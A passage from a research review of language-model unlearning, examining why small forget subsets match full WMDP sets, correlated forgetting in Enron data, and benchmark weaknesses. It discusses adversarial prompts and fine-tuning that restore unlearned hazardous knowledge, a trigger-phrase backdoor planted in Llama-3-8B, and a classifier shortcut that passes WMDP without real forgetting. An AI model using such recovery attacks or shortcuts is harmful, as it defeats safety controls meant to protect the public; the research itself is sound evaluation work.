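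The simpler kind is a list of 20,000 key facts. Zhu and colleagues call the lists Keyword-Bio and Keyword-Cyber, after the field name in the prompt. They contain statements and are unrelated to the words that Pal and colleagues extracted from papers. The more elaborate kind is a synthetic textbook. GPT-4o-mini names ten subfields, writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences from elementary school to PhD level, and turns each point into five chapters. The forget set is the 20,000 longest sentences.

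The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions after RMU, in percent:

| Model and domain | Before | WMDP forget set | Textbook | Fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 67.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, biology | 71.0 | 27.8 | 49.2 | 71.2 |
| Mistral 7B, cybersecurity | 41.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, cybersecurity | 46.8 | 24.0 | 26.6 | 39.9 |

The biology facts had no effect on Llama 3, while on Mistral the cybersecurity facts worked slightly better than the WMDP set. Each score is an average over the three settings with the best balance between forgetting and general ability, so other settings may have caused more forgetting but a greater loss of general ability. The facts are short, and every RMU run used at most 100 steps of four examples, so runs on the fact lists probably covered much less text than runs on passages from papers.

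With a different method, Erasure of Language Memory, the same list of biology facts reduced Llama 3's accuracy to 51.3%, while the WMDP set reduced it to 56.7%. The list alone therefore doesn't explain the failure.

The biology results may be weak because text about "biosecurity" is often not about virology. The two samples that Zhu and colleagues print from their biology textbook discuss community participation in governance and the role of tea in Asian cultures. Two language models used as graders still rated the textbook as more relevant to biosecurity than the WMDP papers, so relevance to the name of a field is a poor guide to what a forget set will remove. Nobody has counted how many terms from the WMDP questions appear in the generated texts. If the fact list lacks most of them, its failure would fit the keyword explanation.

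Zhu and colleagues also removed steps from the textbook pipeline to test whether variety helps. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which is higher when texts resemble each other more. Their unlearning score gives equal weight to forgetting and general ability. For biology, removing all the intermediate steps raised Self-BLEU from 0.758 to 0.930 and lowered the unlearning score from 17.8 to 14.2, averaged over two models and three methods. For Harry Potter, the score fell from 28.1 to 21.7. For cybersecurity, it hardly changed, from 17.3 to 16.9.

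With RMU on biology, however, the most repetitive set worked better than the full textbook. It lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 25.1% for Mistral and 40.9% for Llama 3, compared with 30.9% and 49.2% for the textbook. Variety helped with the other two methods. With Representation Rerouting, which also changes activations, Llama 3 scored 37.7% after training on the varied set and 64.1% after training on the repetitive one. RMU's good results with repetitive text are consistent with its success on just six WMDP texts. They also suggest that the coreset effect may be weaker for methods that nobody has tested at 5%.

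### Correlated examples

The other explanation depends less on the content of any one text. Pal and colleagues hypothesize that the coreset effect comes from correlations among the forget examples, and that it might shrink considerably if the examples were independent and identically distributed. That term is a little misleading here, because a thousand virology papers drawn independently from the same journal would meet the definition and could still be highly redundant. The relevant question is whether unlearning one example also makes the model worse at another.

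In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly, though with personal details instead of dangerous knowledge. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on news articles and publicly released emails from the energy company Enron. They then made the model unlearn some people's contact details and checked whether it still revealed other people's.

Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 14.53% of direct questions about such details. After gradient ascent on 20% of the details, it correctly answered 0.49% of questions about those details and 0.43% of questions about the rest. With NPO, both figures were 0.49%. Accuracy on both groups stayed below 1% even when only 5% of the details were used for unlearning. MMLU accuracy remained at 52.59% after gradient ascent and was 52.47% after NPO, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop.

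Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of similarity to find out why unlearning one person's details makes a model forget another's. For each detail not targeted for unlearning, they measured how much its log-probability had fallen. The fall did not correlate with people's positions in the email network (r = −0.05), and similarity of activations predicted it only weakly (r at most 0.36). The best predictor was the similarity between the detail's gradient and the average gradient of the unlearned details (r = 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO).

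There is a simple mathematical reason for this. Let g_i and g_j be the gradients of the model's error on examples i and j. A small step of gradient ascent on j, with learning rate η, changes the error on i as follows:

L_i(θ + η·g_j) ≈ L_i(θ) + η·(g_i · g_j)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the model gets worse at both examples. This approximation is exact only for tiny steps, but the correlation shows that it remains useful over a whole unlearning run. The correlation doesn't explain why the gradients of unrelated people's details are similar.

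The form of the questions may partly explain the forgetting. Chen and colleagues ask for every detail with the same template, which requests a certain type of information about a certain person. During unlearning, a model could simply learn to stop answering questions of this form, and it would then appear to have forgotten everyone. This is an inference, as they don't test other templates, but one of their results supports it. Fine-tuning the original model on 50 examples, with no unlearning, raised its correct answers from 14.53% to 60.60%. The model had therefore already stored most of the details it could reveal, and only needed training to give the right kind of answer. Unlearning may largely have trained it not to give that kind of answer.

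A repeat of the experiment used 424 TOFU questions about the birthplaces and birth dates of invented authors, where the details come from less uniform text. Gradient ascent on 20% of the questions reduced correct answers from 42.45% to zero in both groups. This makes the Enron template less likely to be the whole explanation, although questions about birth dates also resemble one another.

WMDP papers share no such template, so the Enron result may not hold for them. A direct test would compare the gradients of a 5% coreset with those of the papers left out, and check whether their similarity predicts which hazardous questions the model gets wrong. It would also need to cover RMU, which uses a different forget loss. Without such a test, the evidence that correlated examples explain the effect on WMDP is indirect. The UPCORE experiments, in which forgetting spread to questions on the same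 topic, are consistent with this explanation.

Much of the forgetting that spreads in this way is easy to undo. After gradient ascent on 20% of the Enron details, fine-tuning on 50 examples brought correct answers back to 54.27% for the unlearned group and 54.68% for the others. NPO did no better, at 56.83% and 58.22%. A model that had never seen the emails reached only 13.14% after similar fine-tuning. Of the 19 methods tested, 15 had a gap of more than 50 percentage points between results on direct questions and results after fine-tuning. Much less came back with RMU, at 18.32% and 20.30%, but its score on ordinary questions about the news articles fell from 27.35 to 8.35.

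Choosing the examples by gradient similarity helped when the unlearning method was gradient ascent. Using 10% of the details, selected this way, limited recovery after fine-tuning to 32.19%, about as low as using a random 50%. For direct questions, however, a random 5% was enough.

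## Tests of the unlearned models and of the benchmarks

Two models with the same UE can differ in how easily the unlearned knowledge can be recovered and in what else they have lost. Pal and colleagues therefore ran further checks on Zephyr-7B after unlearning on WMDP, comparing models unlearned with random subsets to models unlearned with all 600 texts.

### Averaging the weights of two models

One check mixes the weights of the two unlearned models in varying proportions:

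θ(α) = α · θ_subset + (1 − α) · θ_full

The interpolated model is the full-set model at α = 0 and the subset model at α = 1. At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two models' weights. Averaging can ruin a network because two networks may do the same job with quite different weights. If the score stays level as α goes from 0 to 1, the models have linear mode connectivity. Researchers usually take this to mean that training led both models to the same region of good solutions.

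UE was almost flat along the whole path for the 5% and 10% subsets, and roughly flat for the 1% subset. Pal and colleagues consider this strong evidence that unlearning with a subset is faithful to unlearning with the full set.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Both models start from the same Zephyr weights and take about 150 updates, so they can't have moved very far apart. Pal and colleagues also plot only UE along the path. The models at both ends already score close to 75%, and a mixture of the two that had lost all its abilities would score about 75% too. Plotting MMLU accuracy along the path could have ruled this out.

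There is another reason to expect a flat line with RMU. Pal and colleagues draw each component of the random vector u from between 0 and 1, so any two such vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Even if the two runs used different vectors, the average of their targets would be about 94% as long as either one, so an equal mixture of the models should still push biology text far from its normal activations. It would be more informative to check whether the two models get the same questions wrong, as Wang and colleagues did for masked and rewritten texts.

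### Adversarial prompts and further fine-tuning

Pal and colleagues also measured how much hazardous knowledge adversarial prompts could recover after RMU on biology:

| Forget set | UE before attack | UE after attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 69.46 | 47.71 | 21.75 |
| Random 10% | 72.43 | 53.39 | 19.04 |
| Random 5% | 72.03 | 51.29 | 20.74 |

The subset models lose slightly less than the full-set model, but the differences are too small to matter. There is no standard deviation for the full set. The subsets' standard deviations after the attack are 0.02 and 0.03, probably expressed as fractions, which would be 2 and 3 points. The subset models are therefore about as robust as the full-set model, which isn't very robust. UE was 35.35 before unlearning, so the attack undid about 64% of the gain from the full set and 57% of the gain from the 5% subset.

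Pal and colleagues also tested whether models unlearned with NPO would relearn the hazardous material. They fine-tuned the models on up to 600 examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, or AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, and averaged the results over three trials. Neither dataset teaches the hazardous material, so any hazardous knowledge that returned was probably still in the weights. UE fell after fine-tuning, and in some settings the models unlearned on subsets relearned faster and to a greater extent than the model unlearned on the full forget set. The gap was clearest for biology with GSM8K.

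Pal and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuning set larger than the coreset can overpower the unlearning. But the subset and full-set runs had the same number of sample passes, about 560, so the full-set model was trained on more varied texts but didn't get more unlearning training. Perhaps repeating 30 texts changes the weights more narrowly, and later training disrupts that change more easily, but the experiment doesn't test this.

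The prompt test covers only RMU and the fine-tuning test covers only NPO, so it isn't clear whether models unlearned with RMU on coresets have the same weakness to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also restored most of the Enron details, so relearning isn't specific to WMDP.

### Arithmetic and TruthfulQA

Pal and colleagues examined whether a smaller forget set does less damage to the model's other abilities. MMLU scores showed no clear benefit, so they also tested the models on adding and subtracting numbers of two to five digits and on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model gives truthful answers. With RMU, the models did well on both at every subset size. The NPO results varied more, though the 10% cybersecurity subset may have preserved arithmetic better than the full set.

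Arithmetic has little to do with virology, so it is one of the abilities that unlearning is least likely to harm. Unlearning does more damage to knowledge closer to the target. RMU on the full forget set lowers accuracy on the virology part of MMLU from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance level. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, also found that unlearning can remove harmless knowledge without standard benchmarks detecting the loss. Separate scores for introductory biology would show whether unlearning with 30 texts does more or less of this damage than unlearning with 600.

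### Does a small forget set mean an easy benchmark?

Pal and colleagues argue that if 30 random texts can replace 600, the forget set must be highly redundant, and that this redundancy may make the task easier than realistic unlearning. They ask that future benchmarks account for the size of the forget set and evaluate models in more ways. A shared framework such as *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) would be a natural place to do this.

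A benchmark is too easy if a bad method can pass it. A redundant forget set doesn't by itself show that, because a method that needs little data isn't necessarily bad. When a classifier does well on new examples after training on only a few, people call that good generalization. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses needs unlearning to generalize in the same way, because nobody can collect every text that teaches it.

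RMU's forgetting carries over from papers to exam questions, which isn't trivial. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a classifier on the WMDP texts and found that it did no better than chance at recognizing the WMDP questions, probably because the formats are so different.

Whether forgetting should spread depends on what the user wants removed. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish data-level unlearning, which should make the model behave as if it had never trained on certain texts, from knowledge-level unlearning, which should remove everything it could have learned from them. Thaker and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the removal of specific training data, and call the suppression of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment".

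The coreset effect is mostly an advantage when the goal is to remove a field of knowledge, but it can be a fault when the goal is to delete particular documents. Suppose 5% of the journalists in a news collection ask for their articles to be deleted. A model retrained without those articles would still know the rest. If an approximate method makes the model forget everyone's articles, it has removed 20 times as much as it should have, yet a benchmark with all the articles in its forget set would count this as a success. Chen and colleagues found that forgetting spread in this way in the Enron emails.

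The same problem arises with Pal and colleagues' idea that the effect would shrink if the forget examples were independent. If a forget set had 600 texts on 600 unrelated subjects, with test questions on each, unlearning 30 of them should not change what the model knows about the other 570, so a method that works properly would show no coreset effect. If the effect appeared anyway, the likely cause would be general damage to the model. Varying the size of the forget set is still useful, but the benchmark also has to specify what should happen to the texts left out. One version could test whether the model forgets them, and another could put them in the retain set and test whether the model still remembers them.

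### Tasks where more or better-chosen data help

In the trigger-phrase task from *RapidUn*, larger forget sets clearly helped. The researchers taught Llama-3-8B to answer such phrases with irrelevant science fiction, using 799 planted examples. They then tried to remove this behaviour with 10 to 80 of those examples. The table shows how often it remained, averaged over three runs:

| Forget examples | Gradient ascent | LoReUn | RapidUn |
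|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 31% | 24% |
| 20 | 31% | 26% | 19% |
| 40 | 25% | 21% | 15% |
| 80 | 19% | 17% | 13% |

LoReUn and RapidUn weight some examples more than others. The rate was 84% before unlearning and 5% in a model retrained on clean data. Forty examples are 5% of the 799 planted ones, so on this task a 5% subset leaves much of the behaviour in place. However, no run used all 799 for comparison, and the larger sets probably involved more training. Pal and colleagues also found that small subsets fell short on WMDP until they raised the number of epochs.

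The choice of data matters more when other facts in the model imply the target fact. In an example from *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, a model may no longer state that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still name Arthur as the father of both. The paper's method searches the model for such chains of supporting facts and selects a small group of facts whose removal breaks every chain it found. When there is a choice, it selects facts to which the model assigns lower confidence. The unlearning score measures how far the model has lost these chains. A score of 1 means that every chain contains at least one fact the model no longer gets right.

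On Qwen3.5-27B, the effects of quantity and choice can be roughly separated for NPO with a retain loss. All runs lasted five epochs:

| Forget set | Examples | Unlearning score | Answers unchanged on nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Target facts, expanded | 236 | 0.716 | 0.924 |
| Targets and selected supporting facts | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 |

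Increasing the number of original-style examples from 100 to 236 raised the score about as much as choosing supporting facts did, but it also involved more updates. Using every supporting fact instead of the selected ones raised the score by only another 0.064 and damaged nearby knowledge much more.

The comparison favours the selected facts, because the score measures knowledge of supporting facts and only unlearning with the selected set trains on them directly. Even so, it shows that unlearning a fact doesn't reliably make a model forget the facts that imply it. The average score over five methods also fell from 0.991 to 0.729 as the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, perhaps partly because the search found fewer supporting chains for the added targets. WMDP doesn't test for this kind of recovery, so a coreset could match the full set on UE and still leave more of these chains intact.

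### Small changes to the questions

Thaker and colleagues have more direct evidence that the benchmarks are too easy, because they found methods that score well without removing anything. For TOFU, they wrote a filter that searches each question and answer for the names of the authors to be forgotten and replaces any match with a refusal. It blocked between 99.7% and 100% of the forget questions, depending on the task, and let through every retained one. The model behind the filter still knew everything. (A fixed refusal does not match the answers of a retrained model, so it fails TOFU's stricter aim.)

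They found a similar shortcut on WMDP. The ECO method uses a classifier to detect questions the model should not answer, then corrupts those prompts. The evaluation software puts a heading with the subject's name above each question. The word "college" appears in many of the harmless MMLU subject names but in none of the WMDP ones, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. Without the heading, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than chance.

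Even methods that change the weights can fail when the test changes slightly. Thaker and colleagues joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. A retrained model gives a made-up answer to the first and a correct answer to the second. In the printed example, a model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both, while ECO answered both correctly, revealing the name that was supposed to be forgotten. Across the test set, both methods did much worse on the retained question when it was paired with a forgotten one. Gradient ascent was more stable, but its answers were less accurate to begin with.

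For WMDP, they introduced the test that Dang and colleagues later used, which puts "SARS-CoV-2" among the wrong answers to MMLU questions. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new answer might have been right. The original Zephyr-7B generally scored higher after the change. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy fell by nearly 30% on college biology and by 28% on MMLU as a whole, to nearly the level of guessing. A variant of RMU with extra training for robustness scored below chance in every category tested.

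Most of these numbers show damage to abilities the model should have kept, and only the ECO example reveals supposedly forgotten knowledge. Still, the SARS-CoV-2 result helps explain how the coreset effect could be a sign of an easy benchmark. If RMU mainly trains a model to break down when certain terms appear, a few papers containing those terms may be enough, and UE can't distinguish this breakdown from a real loss of knowledge. Pal and colleagues didn't run the test on their subset models. If those models broke down in the same way as the full-set model, that would suggest that both rely on the same crude mechanism.

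### Related text that looks less forgotten

Jia and colleagues tested whether common measures of forgetting give similar results on related text outside the forget set. In a preliminary experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then used NPO to unlearn one novel published after the model's original training. Sentences from that novel's fan fiction looked less forgotten when their activations were further from the novel's.

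They then built such related text automatically. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set and generated sentences that the fine-tuning made more likely, which suggests that the sentences contain something the model could learn from the forget set. They also pushed the sentences' activations away from those of the forget texts and kept only sentences that were distant enough. Each of these surrogate sets had 100 sentences.

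The experiments covered three models, three forget sets, and both NPO and RMU. Seven measures of forgetting gave 126 comparisons between forget and surrogate sets. Jia and colleagues called a measure inconsistent if the two averages differed by more than half a standard deviation, which happened in 61.1% of comparisons. Counting the results by direction gives a more mixed picture:

| Forget set | Surrogate looks less forgotten | Surrogate looks more forgotten | No clear difference |
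|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| WMDP biology | 15 | 7 | 20 |

The evidence that the measures overestimate forgetting is therefore strong for the novel but much weaker for WMDP. Six of the seven WMDP comparisons that contradicted this used the zlib ratio, which compares how predictable a sentence is to the model with how well the sentence compresses.

The surrogate sentences also differ from the forget texts in ways unrelated to forgetting. A language model wrote them, and the selection process discarded the least likely ones, so a model might predict them easily even if it had never been trained on the novel. Testing a model fine-tuned without the novel would show how much of the gap comes from these differences, but Jia and colleagues compare the surrogates only with the forget and retain sets.

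The study doesn't test UE itself, because none of its seven measures is accuracy on questions. Jia and colleagues recommend an external test set for knowledge-level unlearning, and WMDP's multiple-choice questions already provide one. The study is more relevant to MUSE's privacy score, which is the same kind of measure as Min-K% Prob, one of the seven.

These results may be compatible with the coreset effect, even though forgetting there spreads easily from 30 papers to everything the benchmark tests. The 570 papers left out of a coreset come from the same collection as the 30, whereas Jia and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that the model represents differently from the forget set. In their tests on Llama-3, the gap generally grew as they required these sentences to be more distant from the forget set. Forgetting may therefore spread well to similar texts and poorly to related knowledge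 in an unfamiliar form. Researchers could check this by scoring coreset models on benchmark questions at several distances from the forget set.
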